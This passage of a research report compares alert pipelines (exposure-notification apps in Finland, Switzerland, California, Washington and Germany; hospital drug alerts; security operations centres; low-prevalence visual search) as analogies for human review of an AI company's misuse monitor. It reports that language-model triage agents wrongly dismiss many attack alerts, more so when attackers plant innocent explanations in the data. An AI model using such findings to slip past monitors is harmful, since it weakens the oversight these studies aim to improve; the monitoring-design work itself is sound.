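Because the steps multiply, raising any one step from 40% to 80% doubles the total effect, while raising one from 80% to 100% adds only a quarter. Designers should usually start with the weakest step, unless it is much harder to change than the others. Masel and colleagues complain that early debate concentrated on the first two steps, including "an odd obsession" with getting 60% of the population to adopt an app.

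The steps are not fully independent, because people who have the app tend to know others who have it. If 30% of a population uses an app and everyone mixes at random, both people have it in 9% of encounters. If instead half the population lives in communities with 50% uptake and half in communities with 10%, and people meet only within their own community, both people have it in 13% of encounters, although average uptake is still 30%. The figures of 26% and 0.4% are therefore somewhat too low.

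The success rate at the third step is a form of recall. It doesn't measure false alarms, so an app that warned everyone every day would score 100%.

### Finland

Finland ran its app, Koronavilkku, from 31 August 2020 to 1 June 2022. *Evaluation of the Finnish Exposure Notification App “Koronavilkku”* (Kitowska, Pihlajamäki and colleagues, 2026) combines the system's records with a survey of 4,061 people in April 2022. Use peaked in spring 2021, when 53% of people over 16 were actively using the app. The British app peaked at 29% of people aged 16 or over. By early 2022 the Finnish figure had fallen below 30%. About two-thirds of respondents had used the app, and 49% of those had stopped. The most common reasons were that it did not seem useful for controlling the pandemic (34%), that it did not seem useful to them personally (32%), and that it drained the battery (26%).

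When a user tested positive, a health professional had to send the code through a dedicated system. Over the app's lifetime staff issued 94,280 codes, and users entered 64,642 of them, or 69%. The weekly share reached 86% in late 2020 and never fell below half. (The paper's abstract mistakenly attaches these two totals to a different result, the share of infected users who received no code.)

The other result, from the survey, is much worse. Of 881 app users who reported a positive test, only about 30% received a code, and 79% of those entered it. So out of every 100 of these users, about 70 never received a code, six received one but did not enter it, and 24 warned their contacts.

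Health staff probably failed less often than the figure of 70 suggests. By April 2022 many people were testing themselves at home, and staff issued codes only for laboratory results. Respondents also had to remember events from up to 20 months earlier. But the system's records show a similar problem, because the number of codes issued did not keep pace with cases in the largest waves. Kitowska and colleagues think high workloads in the contact tracing teams delayed the codes. Among users who received a code, 22% waited three days or more.

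Some regions began issuing codes automatically in June 2021. Extending this nationwide was difficult because local laboratory systems lacked ready-made connections to the app, and the national record of test results was not reliably complete. This was the kind of overload described in the first section, but it affected the step before the warning, so even infected users who were eager to warn others had to wait for a code.

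#### What people did after an alert

The Finnish app gave several pieces of advice at once, and people followed some more than others. Among 644 users who received an alert, 34% did not avoid errands at all, 25% did not work from home and 16% did not avoid social contact. Most followed every piece of advice at least part of the time.

Avoiding errands was about twice as common after an alert as during the pandemic in general, even though a third of recipients ignored this advice. Only 31% of all users said they had generally avoided errands at least part of the time, compared with 66% of recipients after an alert. In contrast, 86% of users already avoided social contact at least some of the time, so an alert could hardly raise that figure. But users who moved from part-time to full-time avoidance of social contact after an alert outnumbered those who moved the other way by about six to one.

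Some of those who did not fully follow the advice had good reasons. The most common, given by 23%, was a negative test. Others were following instructions from health services or an employer, or were under a compulsory quarantine with its own rules. Someone who takes a test because of an alert and returns to normal life after a negative result has still acted on the warning.

All these answers are self-reported, and people who volunteer for a survey may be more cautious than average. The questions also covered only each person's latest alert, so the Finnish study, like the British ones, cannot show whether people responded less to a second or third alert.

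### Switzerland

In *Adherence and Association of Digital Proximity Tracing App Notifications*, Ballouz, Menges and colleagues (2021) surveyed infected people and their contacts in the canton of Zurich in August and September 2020, when case numbers were fairly low. Of 243 infected SwissCovid users, 224 (92%) received a code, and 215 of those (96%) entered it. Earlier national figures had shown that about 30% of codes went unused. The Zurich participants were probably more conscientious than most, since only about a third of the infected people invited agreed to take part. In this study, the app's warnings usually reached people after they had already learned of their exposure.

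Of 192 contacts who had the app, 73 (38%) received a warning, and only nine of these received it before a contact tracer reached them. Two-thirds of the recipients took no further step. Most of them were already in quarantine or had taken a test, so counting only what people did after the warning would make a cooperative group look unresponsive.

The tracers nearly always reached contacts before the app did because of how the canton organised the work. A tracer phoned the infected person, asked whether they needed a code, and passed the request to a colleague who issued it. Meanwhile, the tracer phoned the contacts. After the infected person entered the code, the app took a few more hours to display its warnings. The app was likely to warn a contact before the tracer did only if the contact did not answer the phone.

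Even so, contacts from outside the infected person's household went into quarantine sooner if they had received a warning, at a median of two days after exposure instead of three. After adjusting for age, sex, education and employment, Ballouz and colleagues estimate a hazard ratio of 1.53, meaning that at any given time a warned contact who was not yet in quarantine was about 53% more likely to enter it than an unwarned one. Within households there was no clear difference, presumably because people who live together learn of an infection immediately.

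The app probably did not cause most of this gain. Only eight of the 43 warned contacts outside the household got the app's warning before the tracer called. Ballouz and colleagues suggest that a later warning may have reinforced the tracer's call. Alternatively, people who entered their codes promptly may also have told their friends promptly.

#### From code to action

A later study of the same cohort, Ballouz, Menges and colleagues' *Individual-Level Evaluation of the Exposure Notification Cascade* (2022), matched 285 contacts to the people who had exposed them and followed each pair through the whole sequence:

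| Step | People |
|---|---|
| Infected people with the app | 130 |
| Received a code | 122 |
| Entered it | 113 |
| Contacts of those 113 who also had the app | 135 |
| Received a warning | 79 |
| Received it before a tracer reached them | 18 |
| Took at least one recommended step | 14 |

Based on what the contacts and infected people reported, all 135 contacts should have received a warning, but more than 50 did not. Some of the infected people may have said they entered a code when they had not, or may have installed the app only after the encounter. Phones left in a bag or another room would also explain some of the gap. Warnings reached only four of 15 contacts at work, compared with 41 of 67 in other settings outside the home. A tracer may count someone in the same office as a close contact even if the app never records them as near enough for long enough to trigger a warning.

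Of the 18 people who heard from the app first, 12 took a test and seven called the official information line. Among the 11 exposed outside the household, one tested positive. This was the only infection found early from 85 non-household exposures in which both people had the app and the infected person had entered the code.

The researchers recruited contacts through the tracers, so these numbers exclude the people for whom the app should have been most useful, those whom only the app could have warned, such as strangers on a train. Recruitment also stopped for a time in the autumn of 2020 when the tracers were overwhelmed. During those months, Zurich separated the issuing of codes from contact tracing. Infected people could request a code by text message from October, laboratories and pharmacies could issue codes from November, and an online form generated them automatically from December.

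#### The hotline as a second tier

A warning from the Swiss app told the user to call a national hotline. Staff there asked about the exposure and recommended quarantine in roughly 20% of cases (Daniore, Nittas and colleagues, 2021, *Using Venn Diagrams to Evaluate Digital Contact Tracing*). The app made an initial selection with little effort, which hotline staff then narrowed more carefully. Users who called and were told they didn't need to stay at home had done everything the warning required.

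Daniore and colleagues found that 22 of 29 warned users in a national panel took at least one recommended step. With so few people, the true share could be anywhere from under 60% to nearly 90%. Quarantine on the hotline's advice was voluntary and unpaid, whereas people under an official quarantine order were entitled to compensation for lost wages.

### Automated codes in California and Washington State

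California sent codes automatically from the start of its statewide system in December 2020. For more than 90% of the positive PCR results that laboratories reported electronically, the system texted the person a link, whether or not they used the app. The recipient had 24 hours to "claim" the code by opening the link, and then had to authorise the phone to warn others.

*Defining Key Performance Indicators for the California COVID-19 Exposure Notification System* (Aronoff-Spencer, Nebeker and colleagues, 2022) reports that 1,654,201 codes had been sent by 1 July 2021. People claimed 446,634 of them (27%) but used only 68,107 to send warnings, which is 15% of the claimed codes and 4% of all codes sent. The abstract describes the 27% as users who "shared their unique code", which overstates the number who did so by a factor of more than six.

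The 4% is low partly because most recipients did not have the system on their phones. About 28% of Californians had activated it, so perhaps 460,000 of the codes went to users, and about 15% of these produced warnings. The true rate may be a good deal higher, because the count of activations includes people who had since switched the system off, and because some people received a second code after a second positive test. But even if half of the counted users were not using the system, most codes sent to users would still have produced no warning.

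Automation had removed the wait for staff, but most infected users still did not warn anyone. Aronoff-Spencer and colleagues do not know why people opened the link and went no further. Masel and colleagues, writing about refusals in Britain, wonder whether people distrusted the promise of anonymity, wanted to spare friends an unpaid quarantine, or refused by instinct under stress. Sick pay would help with the second problem, and asking at a calmer time might help with the third.

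Washington State made the opposite change, from codes that depended on staff to codes sent by text. Masel and colleagues report that codes claimed rose from 1.8% to 9.6% of all cases. Both figures are upper limits on success because they ignore delays and include people who switched the system on only after the text arrived. Those people's phones had recorded no earlier encounters, so there was nobody to warn.

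Elder, Arrouzet and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the effectiveness of Washington State’s digital COVID-19 exposure notification system*, studied the year from March 2021. Users reported 155,000 cases to the system, about 14% of the state's total, and their phones generated an estimated 1.09 million warnings. Unlike the supply of codes in Finland, the warnings kept up with the worst wave:

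| Period | Cases in the state | Warnings | Warnings per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha variant, March to June 2021 | 96,000 | 28,000 | 0.3 |
| Delta variant, July to November 2021 | 339,000 | 162,000 | 0.5 |
| Omicron variant, December 2021 to February 2022 | 670,000 | 899,000 | 1.3 |

More users and more social contact could explain part of the rise. Still, it would have been hard to send 899,000 warnings in three months if overworked staff had needed to release each code.

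Many warnings came late. Elder and colleagues estimate that an infected person who quarantined as soon as the warning appeared could prevent only 32% to 53% of the infections they would otherwise have caused directly, depending on the variant. The other infections had already happened or would happen despite the quarantine.

### Losses before and after the warning

The studies measure different things, but they allow a rough comparison of how many infected users sent a warning with how many recipients acted on one:

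| Place | Infected app users who sent a warning | Recipients who acted |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | about 24% | up to 84% avoided social contact at least part of the time |
| Zurich | 87% | 78% took at least one step (14 of 18 warned before a tracer's call) |
| California | roughly 15% | not measured |
| Washington State | not known (14% of all cases, including non-users) | 56% said they quarantined |

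In Finland, four times as many people would have sent warnings if every infected user had received a code and entered it. If every recipient had avoided social contact at least part of the time, the number doing so would have risen by only about a fifth. In California, an even larger share of infected users probably sent no warning, but this was because of the users themselves rather than health staff. In Zurich, few infected users failed to send warnings and few recipients failed to act on them. The main problem there was that warnings didn't appear or arrived after the contact tracer's call.

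The right-hand column defines action loosely, counting a single phone call in Zurich and an occasional evening at home in Finland. Stricter measures give lower rates. Masel and colleagues cite a Dutch survey in which 40% of app users followed the advice to quarantine. In Norway, only 28% of people without symptoms kept to a quarantine request for even one day. Non-response was therefore a problem, but if 40% is the true rate, full compliance would multiply the effect of the warnings by 2.5, which is still less than Finland could have gained by fixing its codes.

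The staff who issued codes had little reason to prioritize the task. According to Masel and colleagues, the system gave contact tracers extra work without giving them anything useful in return, such as information about who had infected whom. Apple and Google also allowed only one app per country or US state, while counties, provinces or cantons often did the tracing, so the people who had to issue the codes had little say in the design.

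A health ministry that saw only how few people went into quarantine might have blamed the public and paid for an advertising campaign, which would not have produced any more codes. An AI company could make a similar mistake if a staff member must approve each referral. If approvals took too long, few referrals would reach the police, even with a good monitor and officers ready to act.

### Germany's green and red warnings

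Germany's Corona-Warn-App, which about a third of the population used, largely avoided the problem with codes. It connected to more than 10,000 test providers. When users took a test, they could agree to share a positive result, and the app then sent the warnings as soon as the result came in, so nobody had to issue a code by hand or ask for consent after a positive result. Masel and colleagues consider this the best arrangement the Apple and Google framework allowed.

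The app also notified users of encounters that the British app would not have reported. It rated each contact by how close it was and how long it lasted, and showed the result as green for "low risk" or red for "increased risk" (later "elevated risk"). Early in the pandemic, tuenews, a German news site, told readers who received a red warning to go home and contact their doctor, the medical on-call service or the health department.

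The advice became milder as the pandemic went on. The Bundesregierung's *Updated advice on action to take in case of a warning*, a federal government page on version 2.25 of the app, sets out what each colour had come to mean:

| Colour | Advice |
|---|---|
| Green | Watch for symptoms and ask your doctor for advice if necessary |
| Red | Reduce contact with vulnerable people, test yourself more often, and stay at home and tell your doctor if symptoms appear |

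By then, users who received a red warning were asked to do less than everyone alerted by the British app had been in 2020. Users who remembered the earlier rules might have stayed at home unnecessarily, and those who had learned that red warnings now came with milder instructions might have taken the next warning lightly.

There is very little evidence on how people understood the colours or whether they acted on them. Helmholtz, a German research association, reported plans for an in-app survey of users with a red warning, mainly to find out how many later tested positive. That would measure the accuracy of the red warnings, but not what people with a green one believed.

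"Low risk" was also the app's normal status, so a user could easily take a green warning to mean that nothing had happened and be falsely reassured. Braband and Schäbe (2021), in *Risk Model of German Corona Warning App*, argue that the app did not assess risk at all, because it relied only on a weighted exposure time and grossly underestimated even that. They also argue that some users with a green status should have had a red one, and that people would have done better to rely on tests and vaccination.

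#### The case for weaker warnings

Masel and colleagues nevertheless favour a milder warning for people whose risk is too low to justify quarantine. These people can still take a test, watch for symptoms, wear a mask or put off a visit to an elderly relative. Testing early also helps the person warned, because antiviral drugs work best at the start of an infection. Ferretti and colleagues proposed an "amber" notice for Britain for similar reasons.

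Washington's figures illustrate the trade-off. During the Omicron wave, about 2% of warnings went to people who later reported an infection. Suppose 1,000 people receive a warning and 20 of them are infected. If the warning tells them to quarantine and 56% comply, as in Washington's survey, about 11 infected and 550 uninfected people stay at home. If it only asks them to take a test and 40% do so, the share who said they intended to in another Washington survey, a perfect test would find eight of the infected. About 390 uninfected people would also take a test, but this would take them minutes, while quarantine would take days.

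On these numbers, the milder warning finds nearly three-quarters as many infected people with a tiny fraction of the burden. Real tests miss some infections, and both compliance rates come from people who chose to answer a survey, so the true comparison could be less favourable to the milder warning. The 40% figure also shows that many people do not follow even an easy request.

Weaker warnings could also remove the need for codes. Health authorities required confirmed results because otherwise anyone could report a false infection and send other people into quarantine. Masel and colleagues describe how a group might mix with students on a campus that leans towards one party, then report false infections to keep the students in quarantine on election day. They propose letting people report their own positive tests, or even symptoms when tests are scarce. Contacts would then receive a milder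 message explaining that the report is unconfirmed, with no request to quarantine. False reports would do much less harm, and true ones would go out without waiting for a health worker.

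## Professionals who face alerts all day: hospitals and security teams

An AI company's reviewers are trained and paid to deal with warnings, unlike the users of exposure notification apps, but this difference may not invalidate the comparison. Hospital clinicians and computer security analysts are also trained and paid, and they dismiss the great majority of the automated alerts they see. Many of those dismissals are correct. It is harder to establish how many real dangers they also dismiss, and why.

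### How prescribing software interrupts a clinician

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software checks the order against the patient's record and a database of known dangers, such as allergies and harmful drug combinations. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes the system at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore. Alerts popped up in a new window when the doctor tried to sign a batch of orders, and the doctor had to respond before continuing. Clicking "Override" let the order through, and clicking "Erase Order" cancelled it. If one order triggered several alerts (one triggered 21), they all appeared in the same window, font and colour, so a warning about a dangerous allergy looked just like a note that the patient was already taking the drug.

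About a quarter of orders produced at least one alert, and clinicians accepted 5.3% of the alerts. A doctor who kept the order but decided to watch the patient more closely had to click "Override", so the software recorded a sensible response to the warning as a rejection.

### How many overrides are mistakes?

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts on average, and rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found an override rate of 90%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies covering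 more types of alert and found override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%.

These rates do not show how often clinicians were wrong. EHRIntelligence, a trade news site, reports an extreme case from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where clinicians overrode all of about 42,000 alerts about drugs that can be risky for patients with poor kidney function. Researchers judged that clinicians were right to override 90.5% of the alerts that advised a different dose and 76.5% of those that advised against the drug altogether. If most alerts are wrong, people who dismiss them all will usually be right, but at those rates the clinicians also wrongly dismissed about 4,700 alerts. The researchers identified five cases of harm from the drugs, four of which followed an inappropriate override.

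*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined primary care practices where the software already left out many unimportant interaction alerts. Clinicians there accepted 40% of the alerts, far more than in Baltimore. The researchers then reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often. They judged 68.2% of these overrides appropriate. The others put patients at risk of conditions such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of the chemical messenger serotonin.

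Estimates of the share of overrides that are inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90% in the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, partly because each research team sets its own criteria for a justified override. Still, inappropriate overrides do seem to be worse for patients. In one study that Poly and colleagues cite, adverse drug events followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 of every 100 appropriate ones.

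Clinicians also consider what they know about the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain common painkillers. Clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and, by the paper's counts, 96% when the patient had not. "The patient has tolerated it before" is one of the most common reasons clinicians give for overriding an alert, and here it seems to have been a real reason.

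### Does acceptance fall as alerts pile up?

Alert fatigue is a fall in appropriate responses from some earlier level, so an override rate measured at one time cannot show it. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition of alert fatigue. That definition used the number of alerts as a proxy. They recommend measuring a sustained drop in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

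Ancker and colleagues came closer than most researchers to testing for alert fatigue. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Each year, a typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders about recommended care and accepted about a fifth of them, and received about 1,000 drug alerts and accepted under 1%.

Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. If a clinician with three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, one with four would be expected to accept 14%, and one with five about 10%. Acceptance also fell by a tenth for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeated reminders. Workload, measured by the number of patients or visits, made no difference.

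Ancker and colleagues found little evidence that clinicians became desensitized to a reminder over time. Of six reminders introduced during the study, only the one for flu vaccination lost acceptance after an early peak, and many patients had probably already had the vaccine by later in the season. Acceptance of the painkiller alerts also stayed between 60% and 66% in every year from 2020 to 2024. However, Ancker and colleagues cite a study of alerts that asked clinicians to recruit patients for a clinical trial, where the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

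The New York results compare different clinicians, not the same clinician under different conditions. Sicker patients trigger more alerts, and their doctors may have better reasons for overriding them. Once clinicians had overridden a drug alert, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient. This could be out of habit, but a doctor who has already decided a combination is safe has little reason to reconsider it at every renewal.

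### Cutting alerts and making them harder to dismiss

If fatigue from too many alerts causes overrides, clinicians should respond better when a hospital removes some. In January 2014 Johns Hopkins Bayview switched off its "intermediate" interaction alerts and kept the "severe" ones. Among orders that triggered a single alert, acceptance changed as follows:

| Type of alert | Accepted in the five months before | Accepted in the five months after |
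|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 2.1% (398 of 19,217) | 3.9% (175 of 4,461) |
| Duplicate order | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Allergy | 21.4% | 17.9% |

Acceptance of interaction alerts nearly doubled, but clinicians may not have changed their behaviour. If there were as many severe alerts before the change as after it, and clinicians accepted 3.9% of them in both periods, then they accepted about 1.5% of the intermediate alerts. Removing the intermediate alerts would by itself have raised the overall acceptance rate. Acceptance of the other types of alert did not improve, although the hospital had hoped it would. Before the change, clinicians were also about ten times as likely to accept an allergy alert as an interaction alert, which is hard to explain if they had become numb to alerts in general. Ray and colleagues argue that similar override rates for every type of alert would be stronger evidence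 of fatigue.

Nine Dutch intensive care units had more success with alerts tailored to their own patients. Researchers randomised the order in which the units switched to showing alerts only for high-risk drug combinations, and patients received 12% fewer of those combinations. Four of the units had shown no interaction alerts before, so some of the gain may have come from adding alerts rather than removing them.

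It is less clear that drug interaction alerts protect patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) covers eight studies, with 43,413 patients, that compared care with and without the alerts. The alerts roughly doubled the odds that clinicians changed a prescription. The odds of a harmful interaction were 14% lower with alerts, but the true effect could be anything from a 44% reduction to a 34% increase. Using fewer alarms can also be harmless. In the randomised trial *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, wards that made heavy use of alarms for patients getting up cut back on them, and the result for falls was no worse than with usual care, within the margin the trial allowed.

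Hospitals can also grade alerts by how hard they are to dismiss. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that mandatory alerts at one hospital stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54.2% and reminders 1%. A presentation slide, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, compares a site that graded its alerts with one that did not. Doctors accepted 100% of the most serious alerts at the graded site, against 34% at the other. But at the graded site these alerts were a "hard stop" that prevented the doctor from going ahead, so the 100% does not show that doctors paid more attention. For the next level down, acceptance was 29% at the graded site and 11% at the other. The slide attributes this difference to less alert fatigue at the graded site, though other differences between the sites could also explain it.

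Clinicians can't ignore a hard stop, but that makes every false alarm more harmful. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, describes an alert that was nearly a hard stop and caused clinically important delays in treatment. An AI company faces a similar risk if it lets a monitor block users without human review.

### Security operations centres

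Alerts usually interrupt doctors in the middle of another task. Security analysts review alerts as their job, so they are a closer match for people who review misuse flags.

Large organisations watch their networks from a security operations centre. Detection tools produce alerts, and central software combines them with activity logs to produce alarms. A first-tier analyst investigates each alarm, and might check whether the activity is still going on, what was running on the server, and whether a colleague has installed something new. The analyst then either escalates the alarm to a more senior tier or closes it, in which case nobody may ever look at it again.

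*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 practitioners and interviews with 21 from seven security operations centres. The title comes from an analyst who said that 99% of the alarms were false but "we still have to look at them". Other practitioners described most of these false alarms as "benign triggers", where the detector correctly identifies what it was set up to detect but the activity is legitimate. One tool kept reporting outdated versions of Java, which many companies knowingly still used. A furniture seller triggered an alarm for a database attack each time it sold a drop table, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data.

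A crime novelist's murder scene could be a benign trigger for a misuse monitor. The classifier would correctly detect a description of a killing, so making it better at recognising them would not help. The reviewer needs context about the user, just as a security analyst needs to know what the company sells.

Different definitions of "false positive" may also explain a disagreement in the research. Alahmadi and colleagues note that an earlier interview study, *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019), found that analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem. Analysts who count only a detector's errors will report far fewer false positives than those who count every alarm that revealed no threat. Kokulu and colleagues also found that managers and analysts disagreed about what was wrong with their centres.

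#### Too many alerts to read

Some survey participants worked at organisations that received over 100,000 alerts a day and had fewer than 20 analysts. That is more than 5,000 alerts per analyst, or less than six seconds for each in an eight-hour shift, so software must merge or discard nearly all of them before a person sees any. At the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, security tools raised 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, while its records from 2002 to 2022 contain 227 true attacks. A single attack can set off many alerts, so the share of true alerts is higher than the ratio of these two numbers, but it must still be tiny.

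Analysts also have incentives unrelated to the evidence to close or escalate an alarm. Some centres judge them by how many cases they close, which rewards quick dismissal. Firms that monitor other companies' networks fear fines and looking incompetent, so their analysts tend to escalate anything suspicious. Both habits would distort figures on how well a centre responds.

In 2013 attackers stole customers' card data from Target, a US retailer. Target's new security tool had detected the malware, and analysts in Bangalore escalated the alarm to the security team in Minneapolis, who took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the team may have been sceptical of the tool. Target's staff had also switched off a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues write that most security centres avoid automatic action because acting on a false alarm could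 disrupt the business.

#### How accurate are analysts?

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one security operations centre (SOC) real alarms from their own workplace. The employees classified 83% correctly but hardly ever gave a correct justification. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for automated investigators, reports that more senior, second-tier analysts identify about 85–90% of true incidents and reject 70–80% of false alarms.

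This is respectable but would be inadequate for a queue in which real cases are very rare. If one alarm in 1,000 were real, analysts at the top of both ranges would escalate about 200 false alarms for every real incident. The poor justifications are also a problem for any company that wants to audit its reviewers, because a written reason for each decision is of little use if experienced staff often reach the right answer but explain it wrongly.

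### Language models as first-tier analysts

Security teams and AI companies both use language models to sort alerts before a person sees them. A model can read 100,000 alerts a day without fatigue, but it can still miss a great deal.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common designs of AI agent on 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from a recorded attack. All five used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and could search the surrounding logs before deciding. The best design wrongly dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst dismissed 70.2%.

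The agents often treated an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records and 30.3% when they returned some. Asking an agent to check its own work made its decisions worse. One self-checking design corrected 16 wrong decisions and overturned 79 right ones. The agents also did about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating it, even though a person would check an escalated alert, while a dismissal ended the investigation.

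Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system to fix these faults. One agent proposes a decision, and another challenges it without seeing the first one's private reasoning. A third judges between them and requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. Using the same model, this system missed only 3.1% of attack alerts.

It also escalated only about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, but attacks made up an unusually large share of the test set. If one alert in 1,000 came from an attack, the same error rates would mean that about 8% of escalated alerts came from attacks. Nearly all the attack alerts in the test came from two kinds of scanning, so the results are little evidence of how well it would detect subtler attacks.

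Newer models have done well on easier tests. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 recognised 48 of 50 real attacks in one set and four of five in another, with no false alarms. Each alert came with a recording of the relevant network traffic, whereas the agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested had to find the evidence themselves. The better score could be due to the newer model, the easier task or both.

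*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested how well models triage alerts from a simulated company network. A model removed about 90% of the false positives, but it also dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks, and more when attackers planted innocent explanations in the data. A model with those error rates would reduce the invented AI company's daily false flags from 10,000 to 1,000 and the number of reviewers it needs from 280 to about 30. It would also discard 28 to 40 of the 90 real cases the monitor had caught.

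Canale got better results by restricting what the model could decide. Fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the model could dismiss others only if it was highly confident. In the first three simulations, the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it. In three new simulations, it dismissed four attacks. The complete system still missed about 40% of attacks, mostly at earlier stages.

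### Rare targets are easy to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the original 2005 experiment, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for targets in simulated airport baggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the bags contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

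Later experiments found the same effect in searches for letters, road hazards and signs of cancer in mammograms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that it also affects trained radiologists and US airport screeners. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer, untrained people can miss 40% or more of them. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that real targets appear in well under 1% of cases in both cancer screening and baggage checks.

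At the invented AI company, 0.9% of the conversations in the queue would be real cases, very close to the rate in the original experiment's rare condition. If its reviewers also missed 30% of real cases, they would dismiss 27 of the 90 that reach them each day, nearly three times as many as the monitor missed. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because participants in these experiments look at images or scenes, often briefly, while a reviewer may spend ten minutes reading a conversation.

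One of several possible causes, described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, is that people get so used to answering "no" that they do it too quickly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared 60 people's searches for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. If they are right, breaks and shorter shifts should help, though that is an untested inference.

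#### Planted cases and other remedies

Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies for this effect, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. The only one that improved detection of rare targets was inserting short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people learned whether their answers were right. It also produced more false alarms.

Evidence on planted test cases is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that they help, while *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they gave no improvement over having two people screen each image. These results are compatible, since planted cases could be better than nothing but no better than a second reader. But a second reader roughly doubles the cost of review, and planted cases are much cheaper.

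If the invented company added four planted cases to each reviewer's 36 daily flags, the share that deserve escalation would rise from 0.9% to about 11%, and each reviewer would have 11% more to read. Laboratory volunteers still missed many targets at rates in this range, so a company might need more than four planted cases, or feedback after each one.

Other experiments have had some success with motivation, rewards and false feedback. A company would struggle to give its reviewers false feedback for long without them noticing.

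### Fatigue, overload or good judgement?

Ignoring an unreliable alarm can be a reasonable decision. Checking one is worthwhile if

precision × loss prevented by catching a real case > cost of checking

Suppose a check takes ten minutes and 0.9% of flags are true. Reviewers would then spend about 19 hours checking flags for each real case they found, so the checks are worth doing only if catching a case is worth that much work. Catching a credible plan to kill someone would justify the time, but catching minor spam would not. A reviewer would therefore be right to read the first kind of flag and skip the second, even if the detectors behind them were equally imprecise.

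People do not always discount alarms so sensibly. Ancker and colleagues suggest that clinicians may use probability matching, responding to an alarm about as often as it proves true. If ten alerts in 100 are real and a clinician cannot tell which, responding to ten at random will catch one real danger on average and miss nine. Someone using the formula would check all 100 or none, depending on the stakes.

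The Boston kidney alerts, the painkiller alerts and the benign triggers in security centres are mostly cases of discounting. A hospital worker interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that staff didn't rely on their system's useless alerts, "so there's no fatigue involved there". More precise alerts would change these responses, while better training or more rest would have little effect.

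Overload is the clear explanation when a few analysts face 100,000 alerts a day. The New York findings are harder to classify. Clinicians became less likely to accept reminders as the number per visit rose, but not as the number of visits rose. This suggests that they struggled to pick out the useful reminders on a crowded screen, which is alert fatigue in the broad sense. But they would have behaved the same way if they had learned that most extra reminders were uninformative.

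The low-prevalence effect is the best evidence that people become less attentive when nearly everything they check is harmless. It appears even in short laboratory sessions with no backlog, among people who are trying to find the target. Paying and training reviewers therefore does not remove the concern about fatigue, although it probably makes them less likely to ignore alerts altogether, as some app users did.

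A company could tell these explanations apart by planting test cases and tracking the results over time. If reviewers catch fewer as a shift goes on, or fewer than they did in their first month, fatigue is the likely cause. If they catch nearly all the planted cases they open but the queue keeps growing, the company has too few reviewers. If they catch the planted cases, keep up with the queue and still dismiss 99% of flags, they are probably doing their job well.

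## Reports of child sexual abuse material, from classifier to police

A hospital or security centre handles its own alerts from start to finish, but suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) passes through several organisations. Software at a technology company flags an image, the company's staff may check it, a national clearing house sorts the resulting report, and a police investigator decides whether to pursue it. Anyone who is short of time or unsure can pass a doubtful case to the next organisation.

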